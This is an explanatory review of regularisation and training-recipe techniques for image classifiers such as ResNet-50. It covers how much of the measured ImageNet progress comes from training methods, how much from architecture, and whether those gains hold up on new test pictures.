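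The exact strength of augmentation seems to matter little in a recipe that already contains several other methods. When Wightman and colleagues lowered it from 7 to 6 in their 300-epoch recipe and also doubled the mixup setting, accuracy fell from 79.85% to 79.61%, only about twice the spread between random seeds. Augmentation as a whole still matters a lot for newer architectures, such as the vision transformers that Southworth and colleagues tested in 2026.

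### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup blends two training pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, defined it as

new picture = λ × picture A + (1 − λ) × picture B

new label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

A label here is a list of probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and bird, A is a dog, B is a cat and λ is 0.7. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The labels (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) become (0.7, 0.3, 0). The loss is then

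−0.7 × ln(probability of dog) − 0.3 × ln(probability of cat)

When mixup blends a dog image and a cat image in a 70/30 ratio, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, if the network answers 70% dog and 30% cat. The loss on such a blend can't reach zero, so a high training loss under mixup is no cause for alarm.

The software draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Setting α to 1 makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The common ImageNet setting of 0.2 puts most values near 0 or 1, so one picture usually dominates. Zhang and colleagues found that a large α made networks underfit, meaning they failed to learn even the training pictures well. Their 200-epoch run of ResNet-50 had an error of 22.1% with mixup and 23.6% without. In the 2018 recipe of He and colleagues, adding mixup raised accuracy from 78.31% to 79.15%, but they also lengthened the run from 120 to 200 epochs, so mixup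 may not account for the whole gain.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into the other:

new picture = mask × picture A + (1 − mask) × picture B

The mask is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere. The label formula is the same as in mixup, but λ is now the share of the area that still comes from A. Each side of the rectangle is √(1 − λ) times the matching side of the picture. If λ = 0.6 and the picture is 224 pixels square, each side of the rectangle is 224 × √0.4, or about 142 pixels, and the label is 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. This label can describe the image poorly if the rectangle shows only a sofa from the cat picture and none of the cat.

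Yun and colleagues reported a ResNet-50 error of 21.40% with CutMix after 300 epochs, compared with 22.58% with mixup and 23.68% with neither method. They used the best score from each run, which slightly understates all three error rates.

Wightman and colleagues use both methods but change the labels. They treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and label a blend of dog and cat as yes for both, arguing that a person would probably recognise both animals. Accuracy was 79.85% with these labels, compared with 79.57% when the probabilities had to sum to one.

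Blending can also do harm. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which training with mixup fails to minimise the error on the original examples, though it also proves that mixup succeeds under mild conditions. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a simpler example. The inputs are only −1 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" a quarter of the time for the first and three quarters for the second. An ordinary logistic model, which fits an S-shaped curve, learns these frequencies exactly. Mixup adds points in between whose average labels lie on a straight line. The best-fitting curve is then flatter and gets both original frequencies wrong. The example is tiny, so it's unclear how much this matters in a real classifier.

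The evidence from other tasks is clearer. He and colleagues reused their ImageNet networks for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Label smoothing and mixup together lowered the score from 39.33 to 37.99, perhaps because soft labels blur the detail that segmentation needs. For object detection, the same two changes raised the score from 79.23 to 81.10. But Yun and colleagues found that mixup lowered detection scores by 1.7 points, so its effect on detection probably depends on the detector.

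### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it over all of them. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives the formula, for K classes and a smoothing rate ε:

target = (1 − ε) × label + ε / K

For ten classes and a rate of 0.1, with the first class correct, the target is

(0.91, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)

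In a slightly different version, He and colleagues spread the 0.1 over only the nine wrong classes, so the correct class gets 0.9 and each wrong class gets about 0.011.

With an ordinary label, the network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, but too much confidence raises the loss when the target is smoothed. The figures below assume that the nine wrong classes share the remaining probability equally.

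| Probability given to the correct class | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.891 |
| 0.91 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.621 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1.027 |

The 2015 paper reported a gain of about 0.2 points on ImageNet. He et al. later gained 0.4 points, from 77.91% to 78.31%, with a slightly modified ResNet-50.

The value of label smoothing depends on what else is in the training recipe. In Yun and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, label smoothing alone raised the error from 16.45% to 16.73%, and Cutout alone raised it to 16.53%, but the two together lowered it to 15.61%. However, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that an adaptive form of smoothing helps less when a recipe combines several augmentations. Testing methods one at a time can therefore be misleading about how much each one helps.

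### Dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of the values inside the network to zero at each training step, so each value has to be useful without particular others being present. At test time all the values are active, and each is scaled down by the share of training steps in which it was active, which keeps the sums about the same size as in training. Dropout can be seen as an approximation to averaging a very large number of smaller networks that takes little computation.

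Dropout works well when memorising is a serious danger. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. The final test error was 16.6% with ordinary training, 10.4% with dropout and 6.4% with mixup. Dropout helps much less when the labels are correct and the model is a modern convolutional network. Huang, Sun and colleagues tried several dropout rates on a 110-layer ResNet with batch normalisation in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) and found practically no improvement. Wightman and colleagues don't use dropout in any of their three recipes.

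### Weight decay

With plain gradient descent, weight decay multiplies each weight by (1 − learning rate × decay) at every step, in addition to the usual update. At the 2015 ResNet recipe's decay of 0.0001 and starting learning rate, a weight that received no gradient would shrink by about 5% per epoch. Only weights that the training images keep reinforcing stay large, which makes the network less likely to use large weights to fit a few odd examples.

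Wightman and colleagues tried weight decay rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 with their own optimiser and got accuracies of 79.66%, 79.85% and 79.73%, so the best setting is hard to distinguish from the other two in single runs. But they warn that weight decay can interact with other forms of regularisation.

Many recipes apply weight decay only to the main weights, exempting biases and the scales and shifts in batch-normalisation layers, but there is little support for this exemption in measured accuracy. When He and colleagues stopped applying decay to normalisation layers and biases, accuracy went from 76.19% to 76.16% with batches of 256 and from 76.37% to 76.03% with batches of 1,024. The case for exempting the scales and shifts rests on what they do. After standardising its values, a batch-normalisation layer multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. These are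 a tiny share of the network's parameters, so they have little capacity to memorise images, and pulling a scale towards zero would weaken a channel that the network may need.

### Stochastic depth

Stochastic depth skips whole blocks of a ResNet at random during training. The input to a skipped block simply passes on to the next one. Huang and colleagues kept early blocks more often than late ones, because later layers depend on the simple features that early layers extract:

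chance of keeping block l = 1 − (l / L) × (1 − final chance)

L is the number of blocks. With 54 blocks and a 0.5 chance of keeping the final one, about 40 are active on average at each training step, which saves a quarter of the computation. At test time all blocks are active, and each block's output is multiplied by the chance that it was kept during training.

On CIFAR-10, stochastic depth lowered a 110-layer ResNet's error from 6.41% to 5.25% over 500 epochs, and cut the training time from almost 21 hours to about 15. On ImageNet it didn't help at first. After 90 epochs, a 152-layer network had an error of 23.38% with it and 23.06% without. After 120 epochs, the figures were 21.98% and 21.78%.

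Stochastic depth looks better at equal compute, because 120 epochs with it take about as much compute as 90 without. But the learning rate dropped once more after epoch 90, which probably explains much of the late improvement, and the shorter baseline ended before that drop. Yun and colleagues later found a clear gain from stochastic depth in 300-epoch runs of ResNet-50, with error falling from 23.68% to 22.46%.

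### Averaging the weights

Late in training, the weights keep moving around a region of low loss because each batch pulls them in a slightly different direction. An average of several positions tends to lie nearer the middle of that region. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) proposed stochastic weight averaging, which continues training an already good network at a constant or repeatedly raised learning rate. It saves the weights, usually every epoch or every few epochs, and averages them at the end. One extra pass over the training images then recalculates the batch normalisation statistics. Ten epochs of stochastic weight averaging improved ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Added to a standard 90-epoch run, those ten epochs increase the computation by about 11%.

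An alternative keeps a running average throughout the run:

average = γ × average + (1 − γ) × current weights

with γ slightly below 1. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested this and a moving window of recent weights on seven tasks, one of which was a vision transformer on ImageNet. On average, the averaged networks reached the target score in 78% of the usual steps. Over the whole set of tasks, this would save about 15% of GPU hours. The best window covered about 1% of the run.

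Weight averaging had a small effect on final scores. Averaged weights performed about as well as weights from a run whose learning rate had already fallen further, so averaging gives the benefit of a low learning rate earlier in training. Most of that advantage is gone by the end of a normal schedule, and averaging could not fully replace lowering the learning rate. It is therefore mainly useful for saving computation, which it does only if the team knows its target score and stops training on reaching it.

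### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation can reduce error without changing how the network is trained. The trained network classifies several altered copies of each test picture, such as different crops and a mirror image, and the software averages the predictions. The 2015 Inception paper reported a top-1 error of 21.2% with one crop per picture, 19.47% with 12 crops and 18.77% with 144.

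Each crop takes a full forward pass, so predicting from 12 crops takes 12 times as much computation as predicting from one. Going from 12 to 144 multiplies the computation by another 12 for a gain of 0.7 points. This is still little computation for a benchmark score, since classifying 144 crops of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures takes about as much as two epochs of training. A service that classifies pictures all day would need the extra computation for every picture, and a larger network would often be a better use of it. Zhang and colleagues tested only the central crop of each picture, so a score from 144 crops is not comparable with theirs, even if the two networks had the same training.

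### Why strong regularisation needs longer runs

In mixup's original results, most of the benefit appeared only with longer training. Without mixup, ResNet-50 had an error of 23.5% after 90 epochs and 23.6% after 200, so the extra training didn't help. With mixup, the error fell from 23.3% after 90 epochs to 22.1% after 200. Adding mixup to a 90-epoch run lowered the error by 0.2 points, while adding both mixup and the extra epochs lowered it by 1.4 points and took 2.2 times the computation.

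An unregularised network can lower its training loss by memorising the images, after which it learns little from further epochs. Regularisation keeps the task hard. For example, mixup trains a network on blends of two images, and ImageNet's images form about 800 billion possible pairs, so the network practically never sees the same blend twice. The gradients stay informative for longer, but they are also noisier, and the network learns less about unblended images from each step. Stochastic depth slows learning more directly, because a block that is active half the time learns from only half the steps.

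Yun and colleagues trained all their ImageNet networks for 300 epochs because Cutout, mixup, CutMix and stochastic depth took longer to converge. Wightman and colleagues tested two methods in recipes of different lengths:

| Accuracy without → with the method | 100 epochs | 300 epochs | 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic depth | 78.06% → 77.57% | 79.79% → 79.85% | 79.94% → 80.38% |
| Label smoothing | 78.06% → 77.99% | 79.85% → 79.58% | 80.22% → 80.38% |

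Stochastic depth lowers accuracy by half a point in the short recipe and raises it by almost as much in the long one. The evidence for a similar pattern with label smoothing is weaker, because its gain at 600 epochs is close to the noise. The recipes also differ in other ways, such as the smaller training images in the shortest one, so run length may not explain all of the change.

Training longer does not always help, even with strong regularisation. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) reports that training with mixup for too long can make a network perform worse on new images. A good recipe has to match the strength of its regularisation to the length of the training run.

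### Is augmentation more data in disguise?

One could object that augmentation is a way of adding data and so should not count as better technique. The best evidence for this view comes from Cubuk and colleagues' tests on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where augmentation helped a small network as much as extra photographs did. The network reached 96.7% accuracy when trained on the 73,000 core photographs alone. Adding 531,000 easier ones, about seven times the core set, raised this to 98.2%, and applying RandAugment to the core set instead raised it to 98.3%.

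But the extra photographs add new house numbers in new lighting, with labels that somebody had to provide, while RandAugment adds a human judgement that a slightly tilted or shifted 4 is still a 4. Zhang and colleagues point out that augmentation in general requires someone to specify which changes preserve a picture's class, and that these changes depend on the dataset. For example, a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2, and an upside-down 6 is a 9.

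Mixup's formula works on any kind of data, but the method still assumes that an image halfway between two others should have a label halfway between theirs.

Some changes to an image that preserve its label improve a classifier, while others make it worse. Zhong and colleagues compared erasing a block of the image with scattering random noise over roughly the same number of pixels. Erasing lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 5.17% to 4.31%, while scattered noise raised it to 6.52%. Finding the changes that help is a matter of technique, and a team can reuse them on its next dataset without collecting new photographs.

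Augmentation partly makes up for missing data. When Cubuk and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the gain from augmentation was up to 3.0 points on smaller subsets and about 1.5 on larger ones. A gain measured on a small dataset therefore probably overstates what the same method would add on a large one.

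## Retraining old networks on the same data

The gains from separate training methods cannot simply be added together, because many of the methods have overlapping effects. To measure their combined effect, researchers retrain an old network on the same images with a complete modern recipe and count its errors again. Any improvement cannot be due to more images or a better architecture, though it may be due to longer training.

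### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It was one of the first practical uses of a network that learned all its layers by gradient descent. The network had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 greyscale images of 16 × 16 pixels. After 23 passes through the training images, which took three days on a workstation, it misread 5.0% of 2,007 test digits.

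The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network in 2022 to find out how much 33 years of research could improve it. He believed the original data were lost, so he simulated them from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. He shrank its 28 × 28 pictures to 16 × 16 and drew random samples the same sizes as the original training and test sets. He also had to guess some of the connections between layers and the scale of the starting weights. His copy misread 4.09% of its test digits. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989, but the extra speed did not lower the error rate.

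Karpathy then added modern methods one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place:

| Change | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, with ReLU as the activation function | 80 | 1.59% |

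Test errors fell by about 60%, from 82 to 32. With 2,007 test digits, an error rate near 4% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so single runs are weak evidence about the effect of the new loss or the new optimiser. The total fall of 2.5 points is far too large to be due to chance. Most of it came with the shifts and the dropout. This fits the training results, because the network classified every training digit correctly after the change of loss, and fitting those digits better could not help further.

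The final version trained for 80 passes instead of 23, which would have taken more than ten days on the 1989 workstation. Longer training alone cannot explain the gain, because Karpathy also trained the original set-up for longer and saw no substantial improvement. ReLU alone did not help much either.

He next tried a larger training set of 50,000 digits. The error was 2.74% with the 1989 recipe and 1.25% with the modern methods.

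The 2.74% run used more data and also about 30 times the computation of the original run. It made 100 passes over the larger set, showing the network a digit 5 million times, compared with about 168,000 times in the original. The modern recipe used only the small set and about 583,000 showings, and still made fewer errors. On this task, better technique reduced errors more than a sevenfold increase in data did, with about an eighth of the computation.

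The gains from data and technique also overlap. The modern methods removed 2.5 points of error on the small dataset but only 1.5 on the large one, so the credit each receives depends on which is counted first. A Shapley value avoids this by averaging over both orders.

The substitute data make the absolute figures less reliable. A collection of 16 × 16 postal digits with the same split, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, is still in circulation, and two people who tried its test digits misread 2.5% of them on average. The tiny network misread only 1.59% of the substitute test digits, probably because they were easier. That figure should not be compared with the 5.0% of 1989, but the steps in the table all used the same substitute digits and remain comparable with one another. Karpathy also monitored the test error while making his changes, which makes the last row look slightly better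 than it should.

Some later inventions did not help at this size. A miniature vision transformer with about the same number of weights and operations did worse than the old convolutional design. Karpathy concluded that he had run out of easy improvements, and that going much further would take a larger network and hence a better computer.

### Taking the 2018 gain apart

ResNet-50 on ImageNet is a harder test. He and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had raised its accuracy from 75.3% to 79.29%. Their paper gives enough intermediate scores to divide up the four points:

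| Source of the gain | Accuracy afterwards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2015 figure | 75.3% | |
| Their own baseline, with 120 epochs | 75.87% | 0.57 |
| Larger batches and half precision, with adjustments to suit | 76.21% | 0.34 |
| Small changes to the architecture | 77.16% | 0.95 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 77.91% | 0.75 |
| Label smoothing | 78.31% | 0.40 |
| Mixup, with 200 epochs | 79.15% | 0.84 |
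| A teacher network | 79.29% | 0.14 |

Nearly a quarter of the gain therefore comes from the architecture. In the original ResNet-50, some layers shrink the picture with a filter one pixel wide that skips every second position in both directions, so they ignore three quarters of their input. Tong He and colleagues rearranged these layers to use all of it, and replaced the large first filter with three small ones. These changes added about 13% to the arithmetic per picture. The teacher, a 152-layer network, improved accuracy very little. The schedule, label smoothing and the longer run with mixup account for the remaining gain of about two points.

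The same three methods also added 1.3 points to Inception-V3 and 1.4 to MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. Training with the teacher lowered both networks' scores, perhaps because the teacher came from a different family of networks. On Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the improved recipe added about 0.4 points to the modified ResNet-50, a fifth of its gain on ImageNet. This is a good reason not to treat an ImageNet gain as a general measure of a recipe's worth.

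One of the architectural changes is now part of what most people call ResNet-50. PyTorch's version shrinks the picture with a 3 × 3 filter, which skips no pixels, and Wightman and colleagues use this version as their "vanilla" network. Tong He and colleagues found that the change raised accuracy by 0.45 points. Comparing a recent ResNet-50 score with the 75.3% of 2015 therefore credits the training recipe with nearly half a point that came from the architecture. PyTorch's older score of 76.1% is the better baseline because it already includes the change.

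### Three recipes for an unchanged network

Wightman and colleagues set out to find the best recipe for that network, and published three versions for different budgets:

| | A3 | A2 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Width of training pictures | 160 pixels | 224 pixels | 224 pixels |
| Computation, with the standard 90-epoch run as 1 | 0.57 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Hours on four V100 GPUs | 15 | 55 | 110 |
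| Peak learning rate | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Weight decay | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| RandAugment strength | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Mixup setting α | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Stochastic depth | none | 5% | 5% |
| Repeated augmentation | no | yes | yes |
| Label smoothing | none | none | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 78.1% | 79.8% | 80.4% |

All three use flips, random crops, CutMix, a yes-or-no loss for each class, and a cosine learning-rate schedule with five epochs of warm-up. The optimiser is LAMB, which is similar to Adam but also scales the step for each layer and works well with large batches. Repeated augmentation puts several differently altered copies of the same photograph into one batch.

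A1 takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 6.7 times the computation of the standard run. "Longer training" here means processing more pictures. A1 updates the weights fewer times, about 375,000 compared with 450,000, because its batches hold 2,048 pictures instead of 256. The larger batches also make each update better informed.

The published scores need two small corrections before they can measure the effect of technique. The 80.4% comes from a single random seed. The average over ten seeds was 80.24%, so the gain over PyTorch's 76.1% is about 4.1 points. Wightman and colleagues also cropped less from the edges of the test images than is usual. This made almost no difference to A1, but with the usual crop A3 averaged 77.7% instead of 78.0%. Better training on A3's lower budget was therefore worth about 1.6 points, and the rest of its lead came from the lighter crop.

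How much of A1's 4.1-point gain is due to extra computation depends on which change is counted first. The mixup experiments of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old recipe gains nothing from a longer run, so if the longer run is counted first, the new methods appear to account for the whole gain. If the new methods are counted first, on A3's small budget, they add about 1.6 points, and the other 2.5 come only with more computation, larger images and settings that suit a long run. Neither order is more correct. Under both, technique alone added at least 1.5 points on this network and made use of a good deal of extra computation that would otherwise have been wasted.

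The returns shrink quickly after that. Going from 300 epochs to 600 doubled the computation and added about half a point.

Fitting the recipe to the network also matters. A 300-epoch recipe designed for vision transformers brought ResNet-50 to 78.4%, while A2 reached 79.8% in the same number of epochs. The optimiser seems to matter less than the attention it gets would suggest. An earlier 400-epoch recipe reached 79.5% using ordinary SGD with momentum, though it also used mixup, label smoothing and automatically chosen augmentation.

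None of these figures include the computation used to find the recipe. Wightman and colleagues ran A2 with 100 seeds to measure how much the results varied. At 55 hours on four GPUs each, those runs took 22,000 GPU-hours, and the team also tried many settings that they rejected. Retraining experiments measure how well a finished recipe works, but they provide very little evidence about how much computation went into developing it or whether anyone could have found it with the machines available in 2015.

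### Credit that belonged to the recipe

Before Wightman and colleagues' paper, published accuracies for ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%. The inventors of a new architecture could make it look about four points better by choosing the lowest figure as the baseline. This can happen without dishonesty. Bello and colleagues point out that papers often introduce new architectures together with new training methods, which get less publicity, and then compare the new networks with older ones trained in older ways.

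He and colleagues had already shown how easily training can change the way networks rank. Their improved ResNet-50 scored 79.29%, beating SE-ResNeXt-50, a newer design that had scored 78.90% with standard training. But this comparison unfairly favors the older network, because SE-ResNeXt-50 had not been trained with the new recipe.

The obvious remedy is to give every network the same recipe. Wightman and colleagues did this for about two dozen architectures. The table shows how far four alternatives to ResNet-50 were ahead of it, in percentage points, before and after:

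| Network | What is different | Lead in earlier published scores | Lead with A2 | Lead with A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | the 2018 changes by He and colleagues | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 | convolutions split into groups | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | extra modules that reweight channels | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| RegNetY-4GF | layer sizes from a systematic search | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

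ResNet-50-D is the clearest case. Its published score was more than three points above that of PyTorch's ResNet-50, but nine tenths of that lead disappeared once both networks were trained with the same recipe. This agrees well with the 2018 measurements, where the changes that PyTorch had not already adopted added 0.5 points.

The table probably understates the architectures' contribution a little, because Wightman and colleagues tuned their recipes on ResNet-50 and didn't adjust them for the other networks. The extra modules in SE-ResNet-50 seem to give no benefit, or even lower accuracy, under A1, but accuracy rose by 0.7 points when Bello and colleagues added the same kind of module to a 200-layer ResNet under a different modern recipe. RegNetY-4GF still beat ResNet-50 by more than a point even with a recipe tuned for ResNet-50, and it needs no more arithmetic per image.

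EfficientNet, a family of networks that Google found by automated search in 2019, was trained with a good recipe from the start. Its smallest member, B0, originally scored 77.1%, a point above PyTorch's ResNet-50. Under A1, B0 scored 77.0% and ResNet-50 scored 80.4%, so B0's original lead in accuracy came from its training. B0 is still more efficient, needing only a tenth of the arithmetic per picture. A larger member, B2, matched ResNet-50's 80.4% under A1 with a quarter of the arithmetic.

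Whether that saving matters depends on whether the budget is measured in FLOP or in time. Bello and colleagues built a 350-layer ResNet that matched EfficientNet-B6's accuracy of 84.0%. The ResNet needed 1.8 times as many FLOP but ran 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips, because more of EfficientNet's running time goes to moving data to and from memory.

Using one recipe for everybody does not settle the question either. Wightman and colleagues took ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with roughly as many weights, and worked hard on a separate 300-epoch recipe for each. Then they swapped the recipes:

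| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

When both networks are trained with the same recipe, the one the recipe was tuned for scores higher. The most sensible comparison trains each network with its own recipe, and DeiT-S then leads by half a point. Comparing DeiT-S's original 79.8% with PyTorch's old 76.1% would have suggested a lead of 3.7 points. Even the better comparison is fair only if both recipes were tuned with equal effort, which is hard to verify from outside.

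### Recipe and architecture in sequence

Another approach is to change the training recipe first, measure the gain, and then change the architecture while keeping the new recipe. Bello and colleagues did this with ResNet-200. Better training raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture brought it to 83.4%. They attribute three quarters of the total gain to training methods, including a longer run of 350 epochs that took 3.9 times the computation.

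The total gain is more reliable than the gain credited to each method. In the sequence of changes, adding dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and reducing the weight decay immediately afterwards raised it by 1.5. The network probably had too much regularisation by then, so that relaxing any part of it would have helped. In a separate test with nearly the same combination of methods, scored on pictures held back from the training set, the same reduction in weight decay added just 0.2 points.

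The pattern was similar in a test on video. For a version of ResNet-50 that classifies short clips, training methods raised accuracy from 73.4% to 77.4%, and the two architectural changes added 0.8 points. Longer training contributed little here, perhaps because the baseline had already run for 200 epochs.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked why vision transformers had overtaken convolutional networks. They compared ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in small windows and needs about as much arithmetic. Swin-T scored 81.3%, 5.2 points above the old ResNet-50 figure. They first closed just over half of this gap by training ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with a recipe close to Swin-T's, including AdamW, mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and stochastic depth.

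They then kept the recipe fixed and rebuilt the network piece by piece along the lines of a transformer, still without any attention. They moved layers from one stage to another, cut the picture into small patches at the input, widened the layers while making each convolution cheaper, enlarged the filters to 7 × 7, and removed most of the activation functions. They called the result ConvNeXt. They repeated the exercise with the larger ResNet-200:

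| | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Old network, old recipe | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Old network, new recipe | 78.8% | 81.1% |
| ConvNeXt, new recipe | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Swin transformer of similar size | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| Recipe's share of the gain | 46% | 54% |

The gains from architecture are convincing here. Liu and colleagues averaged the ResNet-50 results over three seeds, and the spread was usually about 0.1 points. Some individual steps are harder to judge than the total because they also changed the amount of arithmetic. Switching to convolutions that need less arithmetic nearly halved the network's total and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Widening the network then more than doubled the arithmetic and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. But the finished network needs only 10% more arithmetic than ResNet-50, which can hardly account for a three-point gain. Removing all but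 one activation function from each block, one of the most useful steps, added 0.65 points and no arithmetic.

Bello and colleagues put the recipe's share at three quarters, and it works out to about half from Liu and colleagues' figures. These results are compatible because Bello and colleagues tried two modest changes to the network, while Liu and colleagues redesigned most of it, so architecture had more opportunity to contribute. Each percentage depends on the changes the team tried, so it doesn't measure technique's share of the field's progress.

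Training could also have closed more than half of the gap to Swin-T. Liu and colleagues borrowed a recipe from transformers, but the A2 recipe gets ResNet-50 to 79.8% in the same 300 epochs, which would close about 70% of the gap. ConvNeXt might also improve with a recipe tuned for it, so A2's result does not show that ConvNeXt's architecture adds less than three points.

Recipes and architectures also interact in smaller ways. Liu and colleagues turned off weight averaging during the rebuilding because it severely harmed networks with batch normalisation. Bello and colleagues had gained 0.3 points from weight averaging on ResNet-200, which has batch normalisation, so the different results may come from some detail of how each team did the averaging. When Liu and colleagues compare how well networks cope with blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual pictures, they still use the 76.1% ResNet-50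 trained with the old recipe.

### ResNet-50 in 2026

Researchers still use Wightman and colleagues' recipes. *Motivation is Something You Need* (2026), which proposes a new training method, bases its ImageNet runs on A3. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) compares networks from all three recipes, among others. It also includes 34-layer ResNets with "e3600" in their names, which apparently stands for 3,600 epochs, or 40 times the standard run.

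New optimisers continue to improve short runs. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) describes one that adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss. In 100 epochs it brought ResNet-50 to 78.05%, compared with 77.42% for SGD with momentum, and each epoch took about 3% longer. The 0.6-point gain is several times the spread between runs. The SGD baseline is already 1.3 points above PyTorch's old figure, with only ten more epochs. The new optimiser's score is about the same as A3's and well below A1's 80.4% and the 80.858% of PyTorch's newer copy.

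Even with a better training recipe, ResNet-50 remains less accurate than larger networks trained on the same photographs. In Liu and colleagues' 2022 comparison, the most accurate network trained only on ImageNet was EfficientNetV2-L, at 85.7%. It used pictures 480 pixels wide and needed about 13 times as much arithmetic per picture as ResNet-50. Some of the gap is surely due to architecture, but nothing in the retraining experiments suggests that better training could add five more percentage points to the accuracy of a network of ResNet-50's size.

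### Do the gains survive on new pictures?

Some of the apparent progress could come from accidentally fitting models to ImageNet's validation pictures, which researchers have reused heavily. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by making a new set of 10,000 pictures, now called ImageNet-V2. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website and period, and paid online workers to pick the ones that matched each class.

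Every network they tried did worse on the new pictures, mostly by 11 to 14 points. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most. If the cause were overfitting to the old pictures, the latest and most heavily tuned networks should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. The order of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

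Each one-point gain on the old pictures came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, with an even larger gain on the new pictures for each point gained on the old. The best network on CIFAR-10, which used automatically chosen augmentation, lost only 2.9 points on the new pictures, while an older and plainer one lost 8.3, though the two also had different architectures.

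Recht and colleagues think the new ImageNet pictures are a little harder. When they kept only the pictures that the workers had agreed on most, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. They could not rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount. Such overfitting would hardly matter for comparing recipes, since an equal loss leaves the difference between two scores unchanged.

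Their networks were older than A1, A2 and A3, but Wightman and colleagues tested their own on the same new pictures. The last column shows what the line above predicts:

| Network and recipe | Old pictures | New pictures | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, A3 | 78.1% | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| ResNet-50, A2 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, A1 | 80.4% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-152, older recipe | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
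| ResNet-152, A1 | 82.0% | 70.6% | 70.8% |

ResNet-152 is the most direct check, because both papers tested it. The new recipe added 3.7 points on the old pictures and 3.6 on the new ones, so gains of several points from better training are evidently real. Networks trained with the modern recipes score 0.2 to 0.5 points below the predictions, but rounding the slope to two decimals can shift a prediction by 0.4 points.

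Small differences between recipes are much less dependable. On the old pictures, ResNet-50 scored 0.7 points higher with the recipe tuned for it than with the one tuned for DeiT-S. On the new pictures it scored 67.9% with both, although the line predicts a difference of about 0.8 points. The standard deviation between seeds on the new set is 0.23 points, so chance could explain the missing difference, but not very convincingly. Some of the 0.7 points may have come from fitting the recipe to the validation pictures. Picking the best of many seeds is no more dependable. Among Wightman and colleagues' 100 runs of A2, the best seed on the old pictures was not the best on the new ones.

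A new test set of the same kind still tests the network on the same task. Wightman and colleagues also fine-tuned their ResNet-50 copies on five other datasets, including flowers, cars and both CIFAR sets. A1's lead over the old PyTorch recipe, more than four points on ImageNet, shrank to between zero and 0.7 points on these datasets. A3 leads by two points on ImageNet but did worse than the old recipe on three of the five, possibly because A3 trains on small pictures.

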